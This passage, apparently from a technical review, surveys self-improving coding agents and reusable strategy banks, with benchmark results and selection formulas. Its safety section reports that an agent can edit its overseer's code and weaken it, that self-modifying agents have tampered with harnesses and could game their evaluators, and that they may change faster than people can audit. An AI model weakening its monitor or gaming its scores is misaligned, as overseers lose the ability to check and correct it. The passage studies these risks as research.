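One run of 15 rounds cost about $7,000. On a random set of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, accuracy rose from 17 to 53 per cent. At first the agent could only overwrite whole files, but it soon wrote tools for changing part of a file. In round 9 it added a tool that finds where a Python program defines a function or variable. Progress was uneven, with accuracy at 47 per cent in round 9, 27 per cent in round 13 and 53 per cent in round 14.

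The 53 per cent is the highest of 16 scores on the search set, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller than the measured 36 points, but luck alone can't explain a rise that large.

In a second experiment, on competition maths and graduate-level science questions, the agent improved very little. Its average score started at 76 per cent, while o3-mini, the reasoning model it could call on, scored 87 and 79 per cent on the two benchmarks by itself. In many runs the agent simply passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning steps the agent added to its harness interfered with the model's own reasoning.

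### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Self-Improving Coding Agent always builds on its best version, so it can get stuck if every small change to that version makes things worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine can go back to any working version in its archive. It starts from one simple agent with a command line and a tool for viewing and overwriting files, and each iteration runs as follows:

1. A formula gives every agent in the archive a chance of selection, and a random draw picks the parent.
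2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It then describes one general improvement, in the form of a bug report.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent, its child.
4. The evaluation harness tries the child on 10 tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents on SWE-bench get a further 140.
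5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of selection is proportional to a weight:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks that agent $i$ solves and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30 per cent but has no children gets 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be the next parent. HarnessFlow's later rule makes a similar trade-off by adding two terms.

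On SWE-bench Verified, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent in 80 iterations, roughly matching the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions. In the first, the original agent wrote every edit, so improvements to the task agent never reached the meta agent. The second kept no archive and always edited the latest working version. The third kept the archive but always picked the highest-scoring agent as the parent, as the Self-Improving Coding Agent does.

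| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (search tasks) | New agents that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Original agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not given |

Both the archive and the self-editing seem to matter. When Zhang and colleagues ran the full Polyglot search three times, the average score was 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the 38 per cent was not a fluke. But the budgets were unequal. The full search on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without self-editing or without an archive cost about $10,000 each.

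The agent's edits to its own code let it view files by line, replace a piece of text without rewriting the file, and make several attempts at a task before having another model choose the best. Making several attempts is a form of test-time scaling, so part of the gain may come from using more compute on each task.

The agent from the SWE-bench search still worked well with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 59.5 per cent against the original agent's 19.0. The agent from the Polyglot search transferred less well, beating the original by only about one percentage point with two other models.

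### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine's handwritten instructions to o1 are all about coding, so somebody has to rewrite them before the system can work on anything else. In *Hyperagents*, one program can edit both its task agent and its meta agent. Zhang and colleagues gave the meta agent a single instruction, to modify any part of the code. The meta agent can see earlier results and how many iterations remain. The archive works much as it does in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the midpoint in the selection formula, previously fixed at 0.5, is now the average score of the top three agents. As the agents improve, an agent therefore needs a higher score to be a likely parent.

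The main experiment combined two tasks. In one, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted or rejected a paper. In the other, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements during training. The search used a walking task, and the final test was to write a reward function that would get the robot's body as high as possible. Each method ran five times for 100 iterations. The table gives the median score on held-out tests, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

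| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Original meta agent writes every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions rewritten by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
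| Existing hand-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 in paper review is less impressive than it looks, because the starting agent scored zero for putting its answers in the wrong format, and an agent that accepts nearly every paper gets about half right. A fairer comparison is with the hand-designed reviewer, which scored 0.63, or with the Darwin Gödel Machine after people had adapted its instructions. The difference between Hyperagents and the adapted version is not statistically significant on either task, so Hyperagents did about as well as a system that people had customised for these tasks, without the customisation.

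It had no advantage over the Darwin Gödel Machine in coding. Its score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, which Zhang and colleagues call comparable to the earlier system's result.

Some edits changed the search process itself. Without being told to, the meta agents added code to track scores across versions and a file for notes. In one run, a new version accepted 94 per cent of the papers and its accuracy fell to 52 per cent. In its notes, the meta agent attributed this to an over-correction in the version before, and suggested combining an earlier reviewer that was accurate but too harsh with another that was better balanced.

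In a side experiment, the agents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which started as a random draw. In every run they wrote a version of a standard solution to the bandit problem. These runs averaged 0.491 over the two tasks, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the handwritten formula. None of these differences is statistically significant, and the experiment gives no evidence that the agents can write a better rule than people can.

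### Mendel Gödel Machine, Self-Harness and Hierarchical Self-Improvement

The Mendel Gödel Machine, from August 2026, is similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine, and Shah and Kathrotia describe the two together. In both, a model edits a single codebase that is used both to solve tasks and to make further edits. Each system then tests the new agents on a benchmark in an isolated sandbox. It chooses what to change based on logs of coding attempts and on which earlier patches succeeded.

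Self-Harness, from June 2026, allows much less. The model can add or change code that runs before a turn, after a tool call or before the agent stops. Even so, different models found different things to fix. Shah and Kathrotia report that the models' edits included code that breaks repetitive loops and a fix that keeps the system's list of program locations from one command to the next. Self-Harness also has a gate against regressions, which the Darwin Gödel Machine lacks.

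*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* divides the work into three layers, all using the same model. The first layer does the task, the second rewrites the first layer's harness, and the third rewrites the second layer's strategy. The code that runs the third layer never changes. In text-based games, the score rose by 39 percentage points on BabyAI, a set of simple instruction-following tasks, and by 33 on the survival game Crafter. It did not improve on NetHack, a much harder game. The paper attributes this to the model, which was too weak at the game for any harness to make up the difference.

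| System | What it can edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The program that writes solutions | The model and the measure of success |
| Gödel Agent | Its task code and the logic that decides on edits | The model and the measure of success |
| POLARIS | Its task code, through small patches | The model and the steps of the repair process |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Its whole codebase, including tools, sub-agents and overseer | The models, the utility formula and the rule for choosing a parent |
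| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own prompts, tools and workflow | The models, the diagnosis instructions, the parent formula and the benchmark |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | The models, the evaluator, the tasks, the number of iterations and, in the main experiments, the parent formula |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The codebase it uses for tasks and for self-editing | The model and the benchmark |
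| Self-Harness | Code that runs at set points in an attempt | The model, the grader and the acceptance gate |
| Hierarchical Self-Improvement | The task harness and the strategy for rewriting it | The model, the outermost rewriting code, the scoring and the split of tasks |

### Does the improvement compound?

For improvement to compound, an agent that gets better at its task must also get better at editing itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes this holds for coding, and its results fit. On SWE-bench, 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code when each parent wrote its own edits, compared with 26 of 80 when the original agent wrote them all. This evidence is only moderately strong because the agents in a search descend from one another, so one good early edit could account for much of the difference.

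The Hyperagents experiments separate the two abilities more directly. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents from finished searches and measured how much each could improve a task agent in a new domain, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. They froze the meta agent, so it could change the task agent but not itself, and used this measure:

$$\text{imp@}k = s(\hat{A}_k)-s(A)$$

Here $A$ is the starting task agent, $\hat{A}_k$ is the one with the best validation score after $k$ iterations, and $s$ is the score on the held-out test. Meta agents were tested on improving a maths grader, with $k$ set to 50. Those from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had a median improvement of zero, no better than the original meta agent, although the searches they came from had produced good paper reviewers and reward functions. Those from Hyperagents had a median improvement of 0.63.

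A further test carried over only one part of the program at a time.

| Carried over from the earlier search | Median improvement after 50 iterations |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. This is the clearest evidence that doing a task well and making improvements are different abilities, and that a search can improve the second. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) also distinguishes writing a useful update from being able to benefit from one.

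It is less clear how much the meta agents had learned. The starting maths grader, like the starting paper reviewer, scored zero because its output was in the wrong format, so a meta agent that had learned to check the output format would get a large improvement from a simple fix. Zhang and colleagues also tried a harder starting point, an existing hand-designed grader that already worked. After 200 iterations, its accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent, a far smaller improvement than 0.63, and its average error had barely changed.

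Zhang and colleagues tested whether improvements compound, but the results were inconclusive. They continued the search for 200 iterations in maths grading, this time allowing the meta agent to change. Agents from earlier searches reached 0.64 and agents that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that is not statistically significant. The earlier experience seems to have given the agents a head start but not a much higher final score. Improvement also levelled off within a few hundred iterations. The researchers say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

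If the two abilities are different, an agent's own score may poorly predict whether it is worth building on. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes, therefore guides its search by the performance of an agent's clade, which is the agent and all its descendants.

### The case for open-ended search

Both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents keep versions that are worse than their parents. This is part of open-ended search, which collects many different designs in the hope that some will lead to useful ones. Zhang and colleagues compare it to science, where a discovery may become important only when somebody builds on it much later.

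In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, the line of agents that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A gate like the one in Self-Harness would have rejected both. Open-ended search can also try the same idea more than once. Several agents tried to build a more precise file editor, and their scores varied a lot depending on how they wrote it.

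These arguments are reasonable, and the versions without an archive did much worse in both papers. But a small drop on 60 tasks may be noise, so the agents at iterations 4 and 56 may not have been worse than their parents. The Self-Improving Coding Agent also made large gains with a simpler method, always building on its best version. Its 53 per cent isn't directly comparable with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50, since the starting agents and tasks were different.

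Whether to keep bad versions or reject them probably depends on when people start using the agent. A research team can keep bad versions in an archive because it will use only the best one. If an agent changes itself while customers are relying on it, every bad version affects them, so it makes more sense to reject regressions.

### Safety

In both projects, the developers ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits, restricted their network access, and recorded every change. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents they generated, although harness tampering has been a problem for self-modifying agents. They also checked the logs and edits for memorised answers, because the diagnosis step shows o1 the benchmark's private tests, and found no solutions written to fit those tests.

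They are more concerned about what a benchmark leaves out. If it doesn't measure security, for instance, an edit could raise the score and introduce a vulnerability, which later versions would inherit. Repeated self-editing could also produce code that people struggle to understand. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues add that such systems could change faster than people can audit them, and that safeguards such as sandboxes may not be enough for more capable agents.

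A self-modifying agent might also improve its transparency or safeguards if the evaluation rewarded this. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests giving an agent a part that it can't modify, which could evaluate the rest and shut it down. The Self-Improving Coding Agent has a weaker safeguard, an overseer model that checks every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck or has strayed from its task, and can cancel the run. But the agent can edit the overseer's code, so an edit could weaken it.

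Hyperagents does not let the agent change its evaluator, partly to prevent agents from gaming their scores. Zhang and colleagues say this also limits how far the system can improve itself, and suggest letting future versions of the system change their own evaluation.

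## How are reusable strategies collected, stored and used again?

Unlike a self-modifying agent, which keeps improvements in its own code, a strategy bank keeps them in a separate store where later runs, and sometimes other models, can look them up. Entries of all kinds usually go through the same stages: an agent extracts the entry from a finished task, the system tests it to decide whether to admit it, later runs retrieve it, and eventually the system revises it or stops using it.

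### Extraction

The simplest method is to save the execution trace of a successful attempt and show it to the agent as an example on similar tasks. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) tests this on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds and moves household objects. The agent, running on GPT-4o-mini, started with 18 examples written by people, attempted 3,500 practice tasks and stored its successes. Its success rate on new tasks rose from 73 to 89 per cent, and had already reached 84 per cent after the first 100 practice tasks. The larger GPT-4o reached 88 per cent without the extra examples. The gains were smaller on two other benchmarks, at four percentage points for database queries and nine for a game about combining elements.

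A trace contains a lot of detail that matters only to one task. ReasoningBank, a 2025 memory system, instead has a model condense each attempt into short written lessons. It includes failed attempts because they can show which mistakes to avoid. Sarukkai and colleagues leave failures out because it is hard to tell which steps caused them. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), the method that Lee and colleagues compared with Meta-Harness, also collects written lessons. It keeps them as separate items in a playbook and edits them individually, because a model can lose detail if it rewrites the whole playbook each time.

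An agent can also store code, which it can run as well as read. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, established this approach by saving the programs it wrote and calling them from later ones. *Learning and Reusing Policy Decompositions for Hierarchical Generalized Planning with LLM Agents* (Sohrabi, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as Gmail and Spotify. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, each with several versions of one job, such as payments to different people. The paper's system writes one program for the whole scenario. Once the program works, another agent splits it into functions that might be useful elsewhere, such as one that logs in to the payment app Venmo.

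*Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoLib, a system that stores both skills and lessons. The skills are functions for programming tasks and solved sub-problems for maths. A lesson might be a reminder to scale the data before fitting a certain kind of statistical model. On a programming benchmark, EvoLib did better with both kinds of entry than with either alone.

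The best form of memory seems to depend on the task. On a set of planning puzzles, Xu and colleagues report a success rate of 62.8 per cent with no memory, 39.4 with raw past attempts, 62.8 with ReasoningBank and 72.8 with EvoLib. In *M★*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a different order on ALFWorld. In the benchmark's familiar settings, stored attempts raised the success rate from 64 to 78 per cent, while ReasoningBank lowered it to 58. Neither helped in unfamiliar settings. On legal questions, ReasoningBank's written lessons did better than stored attempts. Both groups used stored attempts and ReasoningBank as baselines for their own methods, so they had little reason to tune them carefully.

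### Admission

If a benchmark reports whether an attempt succeeded, the bank can exclude failures. But a successful attempt may include bad decisions that happened not to matter. Sarukkai and colleagues found that some of their stored successes led to failures when the agent used them as examples.

Sohrabi and colleagues use a stricter test. After extracting the login function, their system rewrites the original program to call it and runs the program again on every version of the task. The system adds the function to the bank only if the rewritten program still works. This produced a bank of 159 functions from 30 training scenarios. Using the bank, the system completed 98.2 per cent of AppWorld's normal test tasks and 97.8 per cent of a harder set, which includes apps that never appeared in training.

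These two scores are not comparable with those of an agent that gets no help from the grader, because the system's validator checks each result against the correct final state and its feedback guides up to three rounds of debugging. The gain from reuse, 15.8 points on the harder set, is more informative. Reuse mattered even more for open-source models, which succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time with the bank and almost never without it. Claude, a stronger model, had written the functions in that bank.

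In ordinary use, nobody supplies the correct final state, so EvoLib has the model score its own work. For a programming problem, the model writes some tests and counts how many its solution passes. For maths, it takes a majority vote among several answers, and for longer tasks it judges how many sub-goals it has achieved. EvoLib then extracts new entries from the highest-scoring attempt.

These scores are much more reliable on some tasks than on others. On the planning puzzles, a successful attempt scored higher than a failed one about 99 per cent of the time. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, this happened 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. EvoLib still raised the pass rate there from 29.7 to 40.8 per cent. However, the pass rate reached 37.2 per cent for the same cost when the agent made independent attempts and the one with the best score was chosen,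 so test-time scaling alone could account for about two-thirds of the gain. The planning puzzles are a better test of reuse because the agent attempted each one only once, whereas EvoLib went through the same BigCodeBench problems several times.

### Indexing and retrieval

A bank with thousands of entries is too large to put in a prompt, so most systems convert each entry into an embedding and fetch the entries closest to the current task. An embedding is a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Sohrabi and colleagues retrieve the 20 closest functions and show the agent only how to call them, not their code.

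The relevant entry can change as a task goes on, so Sarukkai and colleagues' system searches again at every step, using the goal, the plan and the agent's latest reasoning. PolicyBank, which Choi and colleagues built to help agents interpret an organisation's rules, lets the agent decide when to search. The agent can call a retrieval tool, read a list of headings and open the entries it needs. This suits customer service, where someone may ask about baggage and then decide to cancel the flight.

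Pan and colleagues use automated search to design the memory itself. Their coding agent rewrites the program that runs the memory, including the format of the entries, the code that stores and retrieves them, and the instructions for using them. After 20 rounds on ALFWorld, the best program kept a small database of past actions and used a model to combine the relevant ones on request. For questions about long conversations, the best program combined search by meaning with search by keyword.

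These programs scored best on seven of eight measures. On the conversation benchmark, the score was 0.459, compared with 0.373 for the best existing memory system. But the programs were specialised. Pan and colleagues tried six transfers from one benchmark to another, and in five the program did worse than the simple one the search had started from.

### Revision and removal

If a strategy bank only grows, it fills up with near-duplicates. Sohrabi and colleagues group functions with similar code and ask an agent to merge them. For example, the agent might turn separate functions for logging in to the phone app and Venmo into one that works for any app. The system reruns the original tasks before accepting the merged function. EvoLib compares each new entry with the most similar old one and merges them if they do the same job. In its experiments, turning off this step lowered the score, especially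 as the library grew.

Some systems also measure how useful an entry has been since it entered the bank. Sarukkai and colleagues give each stored attempt $e$ a quality score:

$$Q(e)=\frac{\sum_i o_i f_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

The sum covers every task in which the agent retrieved $e$. Here $f_i$ is the number of times the agent retrieved it during task $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. An example retrieved five times in a successful task and twice in a failed one scores $5/7$, or about 0.71. The researchers ran five banks side by side, then built a new one from the highest-scoring example for each practice task. This raised the success rate from 64 to 72 per cent on the game about combining elements, from 79 to 81 on database queries, and from 89 to 90 on ALFWorld.

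An example can get a high $Q$ just because the agent tends to retrieve it for easy tasks. EvoLib partly avoids this by comparing several attempts at the same task, some with the entry in the prompt and some without:

$$F=\log(\text{average score with the entry})-\log(\text{average score without it})$$

If the attempts average 0.6 with the entry and 0.5 without it, $F$ is about 0.18. The average of $F$ over many tasks helps determine how often EvoLib selects the entry. EvoLib becomes less likely to select an old entry as better ones arrive, but it never deletes the entry.

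Sarukkai and colleagues also tried a more drastic rule, replacing the worst of their five banks with a copy of the best after 10, 20, 40 tasks and so on. This raised the final ALFWorld score from 89 to 91 per cent but didn't improve the final score on the other two benchmarks. None of these rules directly checks whether an entry has become outdated or harmful, so the agent may have to fail with it several times before the entry's score falls.

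### HarnessBank

*HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) stores complete task harnesses. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it keeps alternatives to its best candidate so that the search doesn't end up making only safe edits, mostly to the prompt. But it keeps only the best harness for each kind of repair.

The system first divides the code into a fixed kernel and an editable surface. The kernel runs evaluations, keeps records and manages the search, and it includes any interfaces that the rest of the system depends on. The meta agent can't change the kernel, so every candidate is tested the same way. It can change the editable surface, which consists of the prompts, background knowledge, tools, control loop and settings.

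The bank is a grid that sorts harnesses by where the edit acts and what kind of failure the meta agent meant it to fix. An edit can act on the prompt, the knowledge, the running code or the configuration. One common failure was "thinking runaway", in which the model uses up its reasoning allowance and returns an empty reply. A harness with new code for recovering from this goes in the cell for running code and thinking runaway. If another harness fixes the same failure in the same place, the two compete for that cell.

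Each round of the search works as follows:

1. The harness with the highest score on the training tasks becomes the parent, and the meta agent reads its results and execution traces.
2. The meta agent writes a batch of new harnesses. Each one contains a new repair or combines repairs from different cells.
3. The evaluation harness runs them on a random sample of the training tasks, and a series of gates screens out the weak ones.
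4. The harnesses that pass run on the whole training set.
5. A harness enters its cell if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the harness already there.

The search stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if several rounds pass without changing the grid. The best harness then runs on a held-out test set.

The main reason for keeping a grid is to combine repairs from different cells. Luo and colleagues report that most of the successful harnesses combined repairs from more than one cell. On a web-research benchmark, for example, the winning harness combined the recovery code for thinking runaway with a check that the agent makes before submitting its answer. A bank that kept only the overall leader might have discarded one of those repairs before the meta agent could use it.

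A language model writes the labels that give the reason for an edit, and they are sometimes wrong. On AppWorld, the meta agent decided that the task agent lacked some knowledge, when the task was beyond the model's ability. The agent failed all 24 attempts at the target task both before and after the meta agent's repair, and the gates rejected the edit. A wrong label therefore wastes an evaluation but doesn't by itself let a bad harness into the bank.

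### The three gates

The validity gate checks that the evaluation worked properly. If the sandbox crashes or the grader times out, the system repairs the fault and repeats the attempt, so the fault doesn't count against the candidate.

The activation gate checks that the new code ran at least once. Every edit has to send a signal when it takes effect, and a candidate whose signal never appears fails the gate even if its score went up. Without this check, an edit that did nothing could get into the bank after a lucky run.

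The significance gate compares the candidate with its parent on the same tasks, with several attempts at each. Let $\delta_i$ be the candidate's average score on task $i$ minus the parent's, $\bar{\delta}$ the average of these differences over $n$ tasks, and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The gate calculates

$$z=\frac{\bar{\delta}}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}$$

and passes the candidate if $z$ is at least 1.96. An edit with no real effect would reach that level about 2.5 per cent of the time, so a few useless edits will still pass if the search tries enough of them. Using the same tasks for both harnesses prevents a difference in difficulty from looking like a difference in quality. Luo and colleagues also list a fourth gate, which requires a positive gain, but any candidate that reaches 1.96 has one already.

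Suppose the sample has 40 tasks and the standard deviation is 0.20. The denominator is then $0.20/\sqrt{40}$, or about 0.032. A mean gain of 0.08 gives a $z$ of 2.53 and passes, but a gain of 0.05 gives 1.58 and fails because 40 tasks are too few to distinguish it from luck. The smaller gain might still be real, and with 160 tasks it would give 3.16 and pass.

The actual threshold was probably higher. Luo and colleagues' results for AppWorld and SWE-bench imply a standard deviation slightly above 0.3, so a candidate would need to gain about ten percentage points on 40 tasks to pass. A gate like this is good at finding large repairs, such as a fix for empty replies, but it will reject many small improvements that could have added up.

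To test the significance gate, Luo and colleagues removed it from a search on TerminalBench-2, the set of command-line tasks that Lee and colleagues also used. The search still chose an equally good final harness, but it added two entries to the bank even though their gains were indistinguishable from noise. It also kept recording false progress, so it ran to its limit of 20 rounds when it could have stopped after ten.

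### Results across benchmarks and models

The main experiments used Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, as the task agent and Claude Opus 4.8 as the meta agent. The table shows the share of held-out tasks that the agent solved, averaged over three attempts per task.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Starting harness | Evolved harness | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench-2 | Command line | 36.1% | 45.4% | 9.3 |
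| LiveCode | Programming | 58.1% | 71.8% | 13.7 |
| Omni-MATH | Mathematics | 54.3% | 66.0% | 11.7 |
| BrowseComp+ | Web research | 16.9% | 30.8% | 13.9 |
| GDPval | Professional work | 43.7% | 52.9% | 9.2 |
| AppWorld | Everyday apps | 41.3% | 56.7% | 15.4 |
| SWE-bench | Bug fixing | 47.4% | 52.6% | 5.1 |

The first six gains are statistically significant. The SWE-bench test had only 26 tasks and a $z$ of 0.78, so its 5.1-point gain could easily be due to chance. Luo and colleagues call that result preliminary.

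Much of the improvement came from the repair for thinking runaway, which turns off the model's extended reasoning only after a runaway has occurred. On the programming benchmark, neither a reasoning allowance 16 times larger nor turning off reasoning completely worked as well. The large gains may therefore depend partly on a weakness specific to this model.

Luo and colleagues tested this by running the search again with other models. On AppWorld, the small Qwen model often gave empty replies, which a check before finishing fixed. A much larger Qwen model and Google's Gemini 3 Flash made careless mistakes. A checklist before submission raised their scores by 13.6 and 13.5 points, but the small Qwen model's by only 1.2. In maths, the two Qwen models had the same weakness, and the small one's harness raised the larger one's score by 11 points. Gemini reasoned too little, so that harness didn't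 help it. A harness that made Gemini reason more raised its score by 15.3 points, but adding the same change to the large Qwen model's evolved harness lowered that model's score by 15.7 points.

The same setting can help one model and harm another, which is a strong reason to record which model a stored harness came from. HarnessBank's grid records the failure, which is useful because the repairs transferred best between models with the same weakness.

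The paper also compares HarnessBank with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with GEPA, a method that changes only prompts. HarnessBank made a significant gain on four of five benchmarks, the Darwin Gödel Machine on one and GEPA on none. But HarnessBank used Claude Opus 4.8 to write its edits, while the other two methods used the small Qwen model. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the bank and its gates from the effect of using a model that is much better at programming.

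### Guidance for later runs

HarnessBank's meta agent writes the harness, while the meta agents in two systems from October 2026 write advice for other agents to use in later runs.

*RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) studies agents that supervise the training of small neural networks. During a run, an agent can rewrite the optimiser, the code that adjusts the network's weights, up to 20 times. Normally it starts each run with no memory of the last. RSI-Opt gives it a playbook of written procedures and a library of tested code. The agent can copy and adapt code from the library but can't change the originals.

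Between runs, a meta agent reads the results and notes from earlier runs and revises the playbook and library. It can also run small experiments. In one case, it trained a miniature image-generating network and found that a newer optimiser called Muon reduced the error in every configuration it tried. It recorded this as an idea not yet tested on the full task. Later agents adopted the idea, and the score on that task roughly doubled. RSI-Opt archives every version that passes basic format and code checks, even if it scores lower than its parent, and uses scores only to choose parents and the final version.

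Three training tasks guided the search, which ran for five generations with four new versions in each. The score below is the number of standard deviations by which the agent beats the ordinary training method, averaged over the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was both the agent and the meta agent during the search, and the other two models then used the same playbook and library.

| Agent's model | Training tasks, without and with the bank | Held-out tasks, without and with the bank |
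|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10.48 → 14.33 | 5.22 → 4.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.33 → 14.10 | −0.36 → 3.11 |
| GPT-6.1 | 9.90 → 14.21 | 0.80 → 4.30 |

All three models improved on the training tasks. On the held-out tasks, the two GPT models improved, while Opus improved on four of six tasks but did slightly worse on average. Lu and colleagues suggest that the stored advice helps a model that would otherwise make poor choices but can hinder one that already has a good approach. The playbook also became more specialised in later generations. Opus scored highest on held-out machine-learning tasks after the first generation, when the playbook contained mostly general advice, and lower with the later versions tested.

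The agent's judgement still mattered. When Lu and colleagues ran the library's optimiser without an agent to adapt it, an image classifier achieved only 35 per cent accuracy, compared with its usual 56. Removing either the playbook or the library hardly changed the results for Opus, which suggests the two contained much of the same information.

*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent to search for programs that solve scientific and engineering problems. Each session ends when the agent gets stuck or its prompt grows too expensive. A new agent then takes over with an empty prompt and access to a database of every earlier idea, candidate and lesson. One query can return the best candidate for each idea, much as HarnessBank keeps the best harness for each repair. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that querying the database costs less than having the agent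 search through files, as in Meta-Harness.

The agent can read anything in the database but can add to it only through tools that check the format of each entry. A server outside the agent's sandbox scores the candidates. After each session, an optional meta agent reads the transcripts, including the agent's reasoning, and compares them with the results. It then writes skill files about how to search, which later agents can read.

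To test these files, Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran five searches on a scheduling problem and copied each one at three points. In each copy, the next agent received guidance from the meta agent, while the original search continued without it. The new agent beat the previous best score within its first two candidates in 73 per cent of the copies, compared with 33 per cent of the originals. After two further sessions, the copy was ahead in ten cases, level in two and behind in three.

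This is a good design because each pair starts from exactly the same point, but the 15 pairs came from only five searches on one problem. The searching agent was the small Claude Haiku 4.5, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 wrote the guidance. Some of the benefit may have come from the stronger model's advice, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model would benefit as much from its own guidance.

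### PolicyBank

PolicyBank deals with a different problem, where the agent correctly follows written instructions that are wrong. In an example from Choi and colleagues, an airline's rules let an agent offer compensation to certain customers who complain about a delayed flight and want to change or cancel it. The airline meant to compensate these customers whether or not they changed their plans, so an agent that follows the text will refuse some people who should get compensation. A memory of past successes won't correct this, because the refusal counts as a success under the written rule.

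PolicyBank has an entry for each action the agent can take, such as cancelling an insured booking. Each entry lists when the action applies, what to check, who is eligible and what to do. It also records any difference between the rule's wording and its intended meaning. Before the agent goes into service, a developer tests it and comments on its mistakes. A second agent reads each conversation and the developer's feedback, then adds an entry, revises one or leaves the bank unchanged.

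One entry needed two revisions. The airline's rules said travel insurance covered cancellations for health or weather reasons. After the agent wrongly rejected a valid request, the second agent widened the entry to include other reasons. The new version was too broad, and the agent then approved a voluntary cancellation that it should have refused. The next revision distinguished unforeseen events from a customer's own choice.

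Choi and colleagues used simulated airline and retail customers in their tests. They found tasks in which the written rule conflicted with the expected answer and wrote variants of each, such as a simpler request, a different customer or a more complicated conversation. The agent saw the variants right after the original task and the feedback on it. The table shows how Gemini 3 Pro did on the airline variants with different kinds of feedback.

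| What the agent received | Average success rate | Chance of success in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No memory or feedback | 1% | 0% |
| Pass or fail only | 31% | 0% |
| Pass or fail, with an explanation of what it should have done | 74% | 48% |
| A precise correction of the rule, written by people | 90% | 87% |

With explanations, PolicyBank closed 82 per cent of the gap between no memory and the human correction. ReasoningBank reached 23 per cent on the same variants. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, PolicyBank raised the success rate from 30 to 72 per cent. It did not reduce performance on the ordinary tasks.

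Most of the new information came from the explanations. One explanation might be that the agent should have offered compensation even though the customer didn't want to change the flight. The second agent still had to work out which rule this affected and write an entry that would also cover the variants. It could not do this reliably from a pass or fail alone, because that doesn't show which part of the rule is wrong.

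The conflicts in the benchmark were originally labelling errors, where the expected answer contradicted the written policy. Choi and colleagues treated the expected answer as the organisation's true intention. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can adopt a correction and apply it to similar cases, but it doesn't test whether the agent would notice a mistaken correction. PolicyBank relies on a developer the organisation trusts, and Choi and colleagues leave mistaken or malicious feedback to future work.

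## What goes wrong when stored strategies are reused?

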